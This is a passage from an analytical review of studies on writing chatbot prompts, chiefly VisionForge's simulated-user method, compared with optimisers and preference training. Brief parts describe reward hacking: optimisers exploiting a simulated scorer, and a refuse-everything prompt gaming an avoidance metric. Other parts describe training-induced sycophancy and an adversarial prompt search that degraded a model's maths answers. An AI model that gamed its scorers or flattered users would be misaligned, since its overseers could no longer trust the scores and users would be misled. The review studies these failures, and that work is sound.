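| Lowest and highest score | 90 and 100 | 46 and 94 | 58 and 93 | 24 and 94 |
| Median topics covered in testing | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Across both tasks, Park and colleagues report that VisionForge chatbots were 21.7% better at avoiding the forbidden behaviour (p = .02). A difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the editors had no effect. The estimate comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences in participants' skill. It isn't clear whether 21.7% refers to points on the scale or a relative improvement.

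The lowest and highest scores are more informative than the overall figure. The best handwritten prompt scored 94 in both tasks, which was higher than any VisionForge prompt for poetry and within VisionForge's range for the assistant. The lowest scores differed much more. The worst assistant prompt scored 46 when written by hand and 90 with VisionForge, and the worst poetry critic prompt scored 24 by hand and 58 with VisionForge. So VisionForge seems to have prevented bad prompts more than it produced exceptional ones. This is still valuable to designers, who don't know in advance how good their handwritten prompt will be.

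The comparison rests on only 24 chatbots, two from each of twelve people. That makes six for each column of the table if the researchers divided the tasks evenly. The poetry figures for VisionForge don't quite fit a group of six. The highest score and the median are both 93, so at least four of the six chatbots must have scored 93. With a lowest score of 58, the standard deviation could then be at most 18.1, but the paper reports 20.2. The groups may have been uneven, or one of the published numbers may be slightly wrong.

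### What participants tested

To count topics, the researchers sorted the test conversations using a list of 14 topics for the assistant and 10 for the poetry critic. The assistant's list includes funding and the professor's projects outside academia. Using a statistical model, they estimated VisionForge's advantage at 4.1 topics (p = .001).

Park and colleagues present these lists as topics of simulated users' questions, so the lists may leave out some things that only a person typing messages would bring up. Some topics also overlap, so twice as many topics may add less than twice as much variety. For example, the poetry list has one entry for poetic techniques and imagery and another for crafting evocative imagery.

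People testing by hand ran short of ideas. One said, "I'm running out of questions." Two participants who built the assistant in the plain editor never got it to suggest contacting the professor, so they made only minor changes to their prompts. The paper doesn't give scores for these two chatbots, so the chatbots may have been good from the start, or their designers may have missed the questions that would have caused failures.

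Simulated users also saved work on the poetry task, where participants who tested by hand had to supply a poem. One participant preferred to focus on the prompt and let the simulated user come up with the poetry.

### A familiar examiner

Both simulated users who determined the avoidance scores were called Ana. One was the prospective student, and the other was an aspiring poet who introduced herself and shared part of a poem.

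Ana is also the persona that VisionForge suggests in the paper's walkthrough. The list of topics for the assistant mentions her by name, so at least some participants had a persona called Ana during the study. VisionForge had therefore revised some prompts in response to conversations much like those later used to score them, while participants with the plain editor had revised theirs in response to whatever they typed themselves.

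This gives VisionForge an advantage that may not carry over to other users. The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained, for example, improved with its practice partner but hardly at all with people. Scoring every chatbot with a range of new personas would have helped. Park and colleagues used a better method for the poetry critics, letting real people talk to them.

### Sixty people and the poetry critics

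The researchers recruited 60 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In the normal-use study, 30 of them talked with the chatbots. In the adverse-use study, the other 30 tried to get compliments from the chatbots. The researchers left out the professor's assistant because most people on Prolific know little about applying to graduate school.

Each person talked to two randomly chosen poetry critics, one built with each editor, without knowing which was which. They spent at least two minutes and six messages on each, then rated it on four seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the VisionForge chatbots came out:

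| | Normal use | Adverse use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidance of compliments | +6.67 (p = .38) | +38.0 (p < .001) |
| Informative | +0.03 (p = .88) | +0.20 (p = .40) |
| Helpful | −0.23 (p = .34) | −0.40 (p = .23) |
| Reliable | −0.03 (p = .22) | −0.17 (p = .37) |
| Accurate | −0.30 (p = .23) | +0.10 (p = .55) |

(One of the reliability figures for normal use is probably a misprint, since a difference as small as 0.03 would normally come with a much higher p-value.)

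The adverse-use result is the paper's best evidence for VisionForge. These testers were people rather than Ana, and they chose their own ways of fishing for praise. Park and colleagues say they used the same avoidance measure as before, but they don't explain how they adapted a score based on ten conversations to people who had only one with each chatbot. If the scale still ran from 0 to 100, an advantage of 38 points is large. The p-value implies that the 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, starts no lower than about 15.

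In normal use, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Park and colleagues explain that several people never showed the chatbot a poem. They asked how to begin one or wanted an example for inspiration, so the chatbot had no work of theirs to praise. Ana always shares a poem, so every scoring conversation tested the ban. The 49-point gap between the median poetry scores is a poor guide to what ordinary users would notice. For them, the data are compatible with VisionForge being anywhere from about 8 points worse to about 22 points better.

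*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) found a similar contrast when it tested models on behaviour policies written for particular organisations. The models rarely broke the policies in ordinary conversations but often did when an attacker planned the conversation.

### Whether quality suffered

Park and colleagues conclude that VisionForge's chatbots avoided compliments without losing quality. None of the eight rating differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the chatbots were equally good. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect a medium to large effect, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

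The main concern is helpfulness, because a critic that won't praise anything may seem less helpful, and VisionForge's chatbots did get lower average helpfulness ratings in both studies. Based on the p-value in the adverse-use study, the data are compatible with VisionForge's chatbots being anywhere from about one point less helpful to about a quarter of a point more helpful on the seven-point scale. To show that quality was preserved, the researchers would have needed to decide beforehand how big a loss was acceptable and then recruit enough people to rule out a bigger one.

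Another limitation, which affects the 38-point result, is that the analysis allowed for differences between raters but apparently not between chatbots. If each editor had produced six poetry critics, the 30 people would have had about five conversations in total with each one on average. Five people getting compliments from the same weak chatbot tells us less about handwritten prompts in general than five people getting them from five different chatbots. The result is therefore strong evidence that these particular chatbots differed, but weaker evidence about chatbots that other designers would make.

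### What produced the improvement

Participants spent a median of 13.5 minutes on their chatbot with VisionForge and 9.3 minutes with the plain editor (p < .001). Part of the improvement could come from the extra four minutes, although participants using the plain editor could have continued for several more minutes and typically chose not to.

The study shows what happens when people get each tool and stop when they feel finished, and keeping people working may be one of VisionForge's benefits. But it doesn't show whether VisionForge makes better use of a given amount of time. To learn that, the researchers could have asked everyone to work for the full 15 minutes.

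VisionForge also differs from the plain editor in several ways, and Park and colleagues tested them only together. Their only comparison of the parts is an informal remark that self-play alone was not enough.

A study with four groups could separate the simulation from the rewriting:

| | Person edits the prompt | GPT-4 rewrites the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person types the test messages | The plain editor | Rewriting without simulation |
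| Simulated user writes the messages | Simulation without rewriting | VisionForge |

The most interesting group would be the one that uses rewriting without simulation. GPT-4 could probably guess, without seeing any conversations, that students will ask a professor's assistant about funding and office hours, and it could add instructions for both. If such prompts did as well as VisionForge's, the simulated conversations would be of little use for writing the prompt, although they could still help a designer check it. If simulation without rewriting did as well, the main problem with writing prompts by hand would be that people don't see enough failures.

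The content of participants' prompts may also have mattered. The VisionForge prompt for the assistant that scored 100 includes information the participant copied from Professor Golbeck's website. If the assistant refers students to her mainly when it lacks facts, a designer can address this in any editor by adding facts to the prompt.

The best handwritten poetry prompt also shows what people can do unaided. Its writer told the chatbot never to compliment users, no matter how unhappy they were or how they tried to coerce it, and so anticipated the kind of pressure that people later applied in the adverse-use study.

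Park and colleagues ask whether people should refine prompts by hand at all, and suggest that the best outcomes may come from minimising direct editing. They think people do worse partly because they can't explore the possible conversations systematically, and that more training in prompting would not entirely solve this. The topic counts support the point about exploration. But the overall conclusion is rather sweeping, because two people wrote excellent prompts by hand within 15 minutes, and the researchers never tried giving the others simulated conversations while leaving the editing to them.

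### Whether newer models still break prohibitions

VisionForge ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If newer models obey a plain one-sentence ban more reliably, handwritten prompts stand to gain more, because the median assistant built in the plain editor scored 77 out of 100 and the median VisionForge assistant scored 96. So VisionForge's advantage may not last, even if the study was sound.

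*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* reported in early 2025 that models still often failed to apply the restrictions in their system prompts. The first reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, which work through a problem before answering, did better on some of its tests but not consistently.

For short tasks, the more recent evidence is encouraging. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. When the models weren't told which words to avoid, only about a quarter to a third of their descriptions were acceptable. With the ban in place, Google's small Gemma 3 4B model produced acceptable descriptions 98.5% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also a small model, did so 92.3% of the time, but only 72.2% when the researchers switched off its reasoning. However, it is much easier to check whether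 a model has avoided a list of words than whether it has avoided praise, and each game required only one description.

Long conversations remain difficult for many models. In *SEQUOR*, even with only one rule to follow, models' accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the fiftieth. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, declined by no more than 12% with one rule, but its accuracy ended below 60% when it had to follow three at once. Most of the 11 models had freely available weights, and none was a flagship. The rules came from users and concerned style or format ("Don't use any pronouns"), since the researchers excluded rules about content.

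The avoidance score can't detect a decline like this because the conversations it is based on stop after ten messages. Professor Shah's assistant could score 100 and still suggest an email when a student keeps asking questions for half an hour.

Forgetting the rule doesn't seem to be the main cause. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could recall facts almost perfectly even late in a long chat. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models on several kinds of instruction, including formats and roles to maintain. They checked separately whether a model that had broken an instruction could still recall it, and in 88.6% of the failures it could. The share of cases in which a model kept to the instruction ranged from 62.4% to 100%. One model accounted for many of the failures,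 but the pattern was much the same without it.

A designer therefore can't check whether a chatbot follows its rules by asking it what they are. Professor Shah's assistant might correctly state that it must not suggest contacting her, then suggest it anyway two messages later.

Having the model keep track of its own rules may not help either. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, an older and fairly small model, followed 89% of the rules in force at the first turn but only 65% at the eighth. When told to write down the current rules before each reply, it followed even fewer. Its lists were almost never correct because it left out some rules and made up others. The rules changed during the conversation, which makes them harder to track than one permanent ban.

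Having software repeat the rule may work better. In SEQUOR, whenever a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level. SEQUOR didn't test repeating the same rule, but the recovery suggests that how recently a model received an instruction matters. For Professor Shah's assistant, the software could repeat the no-contact rule every few messages.

Some bans, such as the ban on compliments, also go against a model's habits. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) measured unwanted habits such as a flattering tone in 16 models, including several released in September 2026. Each model wrote replies at every turn of real conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged them. Grok 4.7 did best but failed 20.1% of the checks. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were flattering far more often in these conversations than in opening replies. These results show that a designer who wants a strict poetry critic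 has to overcome a tendency to flatter. They don't show that the models would disobey a ban, because nobody had told them not to flatter.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why bans backfire, points out that most research on instruction-following concerns what models should do, and that obeying a prohibition is a separate ability. The recent experiments each cover only part of VisionForge's problem: the Taboo games involved prohibitions but no conversation, SEQUOR had long conversations but no rules about content, and EUDAIMONIA had flattery but no ban on it. Together, they make it likely that a clear handwritten ban now works better than it did with GPT-4, at least in the first few replies. It is unclear how much of VisionForge's advantage would remain.

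A partial check would take little work, because Park and colleagues published the best and worst handwritten prompts for both tasks in full, along with the two descriptions of Ana. Anyone could run these four prompts on a current model and see whether "Providing compliments is not useful" still leads to a critic that keeps praising poems. Extending the conversations from ten messages to 100 would also show whether the prompts that scored 94 keep working.

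## Comparison with methods that learn from labelled examples

For Professor Shah's assistant, a supervised method might start from 300 student questions, each with a reply marked acceptable or unacceptable. Training on these examples adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A prompt optimiser leaves the weights unchanged and returns the prompt that scored best on the same examples.

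| | Training a model | Prompt optimiser | Visionary Tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Examples with labels, scores or preferred replies | A starting prompt, examples and a way to score replies | A starting prompt, plus a forbidden behaviour or a person's comments |
| Output | A changed model | A prompt | A prompt |
| Main costs | Collecting examples, computing time | Collecting examples, many trial runs | The designer's time, some simulated conversations |
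| Can the designer read the result? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ways to correct a mistake | Add examples and train again | Edit the prompt, or add examples and search again | Edit the prompt, or comment on more conversations |

The methods overlap because a person's comments can come with labels. In their second test of Visionary Tuning, Park and colleagues gave it five labelled examples.

### Five reviews turned into rules

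The task was to predict how many stars, from zero to four, a critic would give a film. The ratings came from Roger Ebert's website. A language model read the critic's ratings of five films and his comments on them, and turned these into written rules. The rules then served as the prompt for rating 100 test films. Park and colleagues used two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and kept the critic's name out of the prompts so that the models wouldn't simply recall his ratings.

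GPT-4o mini wrote five rules, apparently one per film. Horror films that exist only to disgust get zero stars, and films that waste a talented cast get one. Action thrillers with incompetent supporting characters get three at most. Intimate documentaries about unusual subjects get three, and original, well-made animated films get four.

The control prompt gave only the scale and the fact that the critic had awarded three stars to almost 70% of films.

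| Prompt and model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 gap between best and worst star rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always three stars | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Control, GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Written rules, GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Control, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Written rules, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

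Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given star rating that were right. Recall is the share of films with that rating that the model identified, and F1 combines the two. The written rules raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.74 with GPT-4o mini, but only from 0.67 to 0.69 with Claude. Claude's control result slightly overstates its performance, because it rarely predicted zero stars but was right whenever it did, which gave it perfect precision for that rating. However, the rules made Claude's performance more even across the five ratings, halving the gap in the last column.

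### How partial credit works

Recall in this test includes partial credit for near misses. A prediction Δ stars away from the true rating earns 1/(1+Δ), so one star off earns a half and two stars off earns a third, but the credit falls to zero at a difference of three stars.

A baseline that always predicts three stars shows the effect. The test set has equal numbers of films with each rating from zero to four stars. Predicting three earns 0, 1/3, 1/2, 1 and 1/2 on these ratings, respectively, for an average of about 0.47.

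A recall of 0.71 can therefore mean that the model got only 42% of the films exactly right, if all its mistakes were off by one star (0.42 + 0.58/2 = 0.71). Claude's improvement from 0.61 to 0.65 is equivalent to moving eight of the 100 films from one star off to exactly right. Park and colleagues report no significance test for either model.

The baseline's precision apparently includes no such credit. A fifth of its three-star predictions are right, and its precision is zero for the four ratings it never predicts, so the average is 0.04. Its F1 of 0.07 makes it look much worse than its recall does.

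A balanced test set is a sensible way to test whether a prompt helps a model tell bad films from good ones. But it also makes the control prompt's only useful fact misleading, because just 20% of the test films have three stars. Both models followed the hint and gave three stars far too often.

On films with the critic's usual mix of ratings, always predicting three stars would score between about 0.70 and 0.85, depending on how the other ratings are distributed. GPT-4o mini with the written rules would score between 0.59 and 0.83, its lowest and highest recall for any star rating. The rules may therefore predict the critic's next review no better than always answering "three" would.

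### What the film test leaves out

Park and colleagues did not compare their rules with a trained model. They explain that the best rating predictors need far more data and that matching those predictors was not their goal. But five films would have been enough for some comparisons, most obviously with a prompt that contains the five reviews unchanged, as examples. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether turning the reviews into rules helped, or whether any prompt with the same information would have done as well.

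Rules derived from a different critic's reviews would be another useful control. If those rules raised the scores just as much, the improvement would come from general advice about judging films rather than from this critic's taste.

The test also ran without human involvement. Existing reviews stood in for the critic's reactions, and nobody checked the rules before the models used them. Claude's list needed checking because one rule gives certain animated films five stars, although the scale ends at four, and adds bonus points if Johnny Depp voices the hero. Another rule takes a star off historical and action films that have mostly white, male-led casts and don't include other perspectives. That rule may not reflect the critic's views at all, since GPT-4o mini's list has nothing like it.

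The main advantage of written rules over a trained model is that people can read and edit them. A critic could have deleted the dubious rules from this list in a minute, but the film test didn't include that step.

### Showing instead of telling

*Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) compared people's prompts with methods that learn from their examples. It introduced DITTO, which trains a model on a handful of examples that a user has chosen or written. DITTO treats the user's examples as better than the model's own attempts at the same task, and trains the model on the difference.

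Participants in the user study chose email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and provided example emails. They also wrote prompts for the same purpose and revised them after seeing the results. They then compared emails from five methods:

| Method | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Ordinary training on the examples | 55.5% |
| Examples placed in the prompt | 51.6% |
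| The participant's own prompt | 46.9% |
| No examples or custom instructions | 27.3% |

DITTO was significantly better than every other method. Participants' own prompts were much better than nothing but came fourth.

The result makes sense for email, because people can recognise their own style more easily than they can describe it. It probably applies less to Professor Shah's policy, which fits in one sentence. Writing examples for her assistant would also take more work, since a few good replies about research wouldn't show what to do when a student asks for directions to her office.

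### Training on many people's preferences

Kirk and colleagues made a larger comparison in PRISM-X, the experiment whose simulated users were very unlike real ones. Its 530 participants talked to four chatbots, two of which had learned from labelled data. The labels were ratings that 1,500 people, including these participants, gave to various models' replies in 2023.

All four chatbots used versions of Llama 3.1, whose weights are freely available. The first was the standard model with 8 billion weights. The second was the same model after further training on everyone's ratings, and the third also learned from each person's own ratings. The fourth had no further training, but its system prompt described the user, either with demographic facts alone or with those facts plus GPT-4o's summary of the user's preferences and past conversations.

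The training used direct preference optimisation, which works on pairs of replies to the same message. For each reply, let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model in training is to write it than the original model was. If r₁ belongs to the reply the person preferred and r₂ to the other one, the software adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ(β(r₁ − r₂)).

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the new model departs from the original. The expression gets smaller as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other. Calculating it does not require knowing why the person preferred that reply.

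To personalise the model, the software also learned ten "soft tokens" for each user. These go before the conversation like words in a prompt, but they are numbers rather than readable text.

| Chatbot | Chosen as best first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the standard model (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on everyone's ratings and the user's own | 31.8% | +5.8 |
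| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's ratings, and personal preferences added only about 1.5 points. The descriptions made the chatbot less popular, even though they used 175 or 581 tokens per user, compared with ten for the personalised model.

This is weak evidence against prompting in general. Kirk and colleagues point out that their prompted chatbots ran on small models and that they did not try to optimise the prompts. The prompted chatbots also wrote the shortest replies, averaging 262 characters at first, compared with 355 for the trained ones. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a person would choose a reply by 1.57. Once the analysis accounted for length, the prompted chatbots no longer ranked significantly below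 the standard model. A designer who noticed this could have asked for longer replies in the prompt.

The trained chatbots also picked up habits that nobody had asked for. On a ten-point scale, they scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for acting like a friend, and people gave higher ratings to chatbots with more of either trait. This would be a serious problem for the poetry critic from the VisionForge study. If poets enjoy compliments and rate them highly, a chatbot trained on their ratings would learn the behaviour that its designer wants to forbid. To remove that behaviour, the designer would have to change the ratings or train against it, whereas a written rule can be removed by deleting a line.

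PRISM-X also shows how easily people can check a written specification, which they could not do with ten soft tokens. In 2023, participants described in a few sentences how they wanted AI to behave. When they reread their descriptions two years later, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences, and 47% made changes, mostly small ones.

### How GEPA searches for a prompt

A prompt optimiser can use labelled examples and still produce something readable. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that resembles VisionForge in having a language model read what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. GEPA then tests whether the rewrite helped:

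1. GEPA divides the examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on the whole selection set.
2. It picks one of the prompts found so far. At first, there is only the starting prompt.
3. It runs this prompt on three examples from the feedback set. It records the output, the scores and any written feedback, such as which instructions an answer broke.
4. A language model reads these records and rewrites the prompt.
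5. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three examples and discards it unless the average score rises. If the score does rise, GEPA keeps the prompt and scores it on the whole selection set.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget of runs is spent. GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

Always improving the best prompt so far would be the obvious choice in step 2, but the search can then get stuck on variations of one idea. GEPA instead looks at which prompt does best on each example. Suppose three prompts for Professor Shah's assistant have these scores on four questions:

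| Prompt | Research | Funding | Office visits | Mentoring | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Prompt A scores highest on three questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A with 75% probability and B with 25%. It never picks C, which has a higher average than B but doesn't score highest on any question. Prompt B remains a candidate because it contains something useful about mentoring.

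Agrawal and colleagues tested this choice on four tasks. GEPA improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for a version that always revised the best prompt.

The check in step 5 also limits the harm from a wrong diagnosis. VisionForge adds its rules to the prompt whether or not it has identified the real trigger, whereas GEPA discards a rewrite that doesn't raise the score. But three examples are a weak test. If a chatbot handles each example correctly half the time and the rewrite doesn't change that, the new score will be higher by luck in 34% of cases. The larger selection set is meant to expose prompts that passed this way.

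### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. Both started from Qwen3 8B, another small model. GRPO had 24,000 runs for each task, while GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051. The scores are from test questions that neither method had used:

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
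| Answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Finding the documents needed to check a claim (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Getting help from an outside model without revealing private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Obeying unfamiliar rules about the answer (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other maths problems (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

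GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks, and its overall average was 54.9 against 48.9. It did best where the starting prompt left out how to do the task. For HotpotQA, the starting prompt for one step only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version adds that the first search has usually found only part of the answer, and that the next query should look for what is still missing.

But reinforcement learning might have done better with more extensive training. Agrawal and colleagues mostly trained only a small set of added weights, which takes fewer computing resources, although training all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap. They also mention that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of runs. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, so it may not have had enough runs to learn that task.

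GEPA still needs data. Each task had between 90 and 450 examples for feedback and selection, compared with five reviews in the film test. Running GEPA on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, cost only $86, or about $14 per task. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 12.2 points, about twice as much as two earlier optimisers, MIPROv2 (5.6) and TextGrad (6.1). Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points. A designer who switches to a new model can therefore keep the prompt, but would lose any changes made to the old model's weights.

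The IFBench results are less encouraging for a chatbot that will face unexpected requests. The test rules differed from those in the examples, and GEPA gained only 1.7 points. A variant that merges parts of different prompts scored 28.2, well below the starting prompt. Perhaps the optimised prompts contained too much advice that suited only the rules in the examples.

PUPA is the task most like avoiding a forbidden behaviour, because the system must not reveal a user's private details. Its score also includes response quality, which matters because an optimiser will select any prompt that scores higher, however it does so. If Professor Shah's assistant were scored only on whether it avoided suggesting contact, a prompt that made it refuse every question would get a perfect score.

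A designer without labelled examples could use VisionForge's simulated users to generate conversations and its flags to score them. GEPA would then test hundreds of rewrites against the same simulated users and the same flagging check. It could therefore find prompts that exploit weaknesses in both but do hardly any better with real people, as happened with Suh and colleagues' assistant.

Reading a prompt isn't always enough to predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find harmless-looking additions that made a model do worse. The resulting prompt for competition maths included statements that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the words "final answer" instead of the actual answer. Few people would have predicted this drop from reading the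 prompt, but a handful of test questions would have revealed it.

### Which kind of input people find easiest

These experiments measure results, but a method also has to suit the person using it. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people without programming experience to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments in three ways. The comments came from political videos about gun control. Each participant first marked 100 of them as "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers a personal standard for judging the filters. Participants then had 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order:

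- With the labelling tool, they marked more comments, and a simple model learned from the marks. The tool kept choosing the comments it was least sure about.
- With the rule tool, they listed words and phrases that a comment must or must not contain for the filter to remove it.
- With the prompting tool, they described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they liked, and GPT-4 applied the description.

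Prompting generally produced better filters, and did so faster. The filters from all three tools were about equally precise in what they removed, but the prompted ones caught more of the unwanted comments. Some of this advantage probably comes from GPT-4, which could already recognise insults and political content, while the labelling tool's model had to learn each person's standard from a few minutes of labelling. The study therefore compares three complete tools and does not isolate the effect of how people express their preferences.

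The participants did not all prefer prompting. They found prompting easiest when they had a clear, general idea, labelling easiest when they could sense what they disliked but not define it, and rules easiest when they wanted to block a particular topic or event. Professor Shah's policy is clear and general, so it suits a prompt, while a critic's taste in films is closer to the preferences people would rather show through examples.

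All three tools were hard to improve after a good start. With prompting, the filters often stopped improving within the first five minutes, and participants struggled to convey the finer points of their preferences. Some responded by pasting misclassified comments into their prompts as examples, and others wrote prompts that resembled lists of rules.

Wang and colleagues suggest that future tools could propose prompts based on a person's labels. The film test similarly turned ratings and comments into rules. GEPA can also accept a person's written explanation alongside each score, though Agrawal and colleagues did not report testing this. A designer could therefore start by commenting on a few simulated conversations, save the comments with the conversations, and give both to an optimiser once there are enough.

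Written criteria can also guide training. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to improve a model's writing, scoring the text against rubrics they aligned with human experts. Experts can read the rubrics, though not the trained model's weights, so they can change a criterion they disagree with before the next round of training.

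## Whether people can tell that they succeeded

Designers can't tell whether a prompt works just by reading it. After building each chatbot, the 12 participants in the VisionForge study rated their confidence that it would avoid the forbidden behaviour. The VisionForge chatbots got higher avoidance scores than those built with the plain editor, but Park and colleagues report no significant difference in participants' confidence or in workload, which the same survey covered.

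### How much twelve people's ratings can show

The survey found no significant difference in confidence, but it may have been too small to detect one. Park and colleagues give no averages for the survey, but we can roughly estimate what it could have detected. If people used a seven-point scale, and the gap between each person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study of 12 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 1.3 points. It would miss a half-point difference about four times out of five.

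The level of confidence matters as much as the difference. If participants typically gave both chatbots six out of seven, some were too confident in their handwritten prompts, since one handwritten assistant scored only 46 out of 100 for avoidance. If they typically gave both three out of seven, most underestimated what they had built with VisionForge, since every professor's assistant made with it scored at least 90, although the weakest poetry critic scored 58. It would also help to know whether people with better chatbots were more confident, but Park and colleagues don't report this.

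Participants had little evidence of whether they had succeeded. Each built one chatbot with VisionForge and a different one with the plain editor, so nobody could compare two versions of the same assistant. A few test conversations wouldn't have been enough to tell. If one chatbot fails in 10% of conversations and another in 40%, and a designer runs three conversations with each, there is about a one in three chance that the better chatbot won't show fewer failures.

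Some participants may have been right to see no difference. In the crowd tests, the poetry critics differed greatly only when people tried to get praise from them, which a designer testing ordinary requests might never do.

### Agency, speed and coverage

In interviews at the end of the study, participants explained their doubts about VisionForge. They felt more in control when they typed the test messages themselves, and they believed they could build a chatbot more reliably that way. One said that the plain editor offered "a lot more agency" and let them identify very specific things to change. Teachers who tried TeachTune similarly complained that they couldn't intervene in automated conversations.

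Another participant found that VisionForge generated text too quickly to digest. Participants also wondered whether the simulated user had covered "the breadth of things that you can possibly ask", even though they typically covered at least twice as many topics with VisionForge as with the plain editor. Seeing many topics may make it easier to imagine others, while someone who runs out of ideas after typing a few questions has less reason to suspect that anything is missing.

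Park and colleagues report that participants were confident they had collected varied conversations but unsure whether they had improved the prompt. They were often "surprised this works". So the rewriting may have troubled them more than the simulation. They could watch the conversations, but GPT-4 changed the whole prompt in one step, and they had to run more conversations to find out whether the changes helped.

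These interviews are weak evidence of what caused the ratings, because people can describe how a tool felt to use without knowing why they chose a particular survey rating. Some reasons also came from single participants, and not everyone felt the same way. One said the simulated user made the work much easier and was critical for keeping their attention.

### Whether the confidence was misplaced

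Park and colleagues conclude that the plain editor led to "quicker but misplaced confidence", which they say agrees with the findings of *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*. They think prompting seems easy because it uses ordinary language, so people assume that more control over the prompt will give them a better chatbot. They also suggest that participants spent longer with VisionForge because they recognised that their prompts were inadequate.

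The two participants who never got their handwritten assistants to suggest contacting the professor may fit this description, since they saw no failures and changed little. But a simpler explanation for the extra time is that simulated conversations take a while to generate and read. And without the survey averages, we don't know whether people were highly confident in their handwritten prompts to begin with.

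Better evidence supports the broader idea that people misjudge what a prompt will do. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes an experiment in which people designed personalised chatbots and judged how strongly each would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. However, the researchers calculated the correct answers from the model's internal activity, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in that calculation.

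*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports similar difficulties. When people predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its system prompt, their typical error was 0.6 to 0.7, while the behaviour scores changed by only about 0.24 on average as conversations went on. The researchers concluded that seeing typical replies wasn't enough for people to judge the chatbot's behaviour accurately.

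The two experiments make overconfidence plausible in general, but neither compared testing by hand with watching a simulation, so they don't show that a plain editor causes more overconfidence than VisionForge does.

### A tool that people did believe in

ConstitutionMaker made a much better impression on its users. Petridis and colleagues had 14 professionals at a large technology company write rules for two chatbots, one that helped plan holidays and one that helped plan meals. Each person spent 20 minutes with ConstitutionMaker and 20 minutes with a reduced version that showed only one reply at a time and left people to write the rules themselves. They then rated both tools on a seven-point scale:

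| | ConstitutionMaker | Reduced version | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could write rules that guide the chatbot effectively | 5.79 | 4.00 | .007 |
| Could easily turn feedback into rules | 5.86 | 3.93 | .006 |
| Could write rules quickly and efficiently | 5.86 | 3.64 | .004 |
| Had to work hard mentally | 3.00 | 5.21 | .002 |
| Rules written per chatbot (a count, not a rating) | 6.78 | 4.42 | < .001 |

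Twelve of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker. The only question without a significant difference was whether people could think of more diverse rules (p = .06).

Nobody independently measured how the chatbots behaved. When participants rewound a conversation, they thought the chatbots followed ConstitutionMaker's rules better, but they knew which tool they were using and had just chosen the rules. More rules don't necessarily make a better chatbot, and Petridis and colleagues had encouraged everyone to aim for at least ten per chatbot, which favoured a tool that writes rules for people.

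Designers can easily overestimate their own improvements. In the Roleplay-doh study, counsellors who rated the simulated patients blind saw less than half the gain in authenticity that the patients' designers had reported. The benefit of ConstitutionMaker may likewise be smaller than its users believed.

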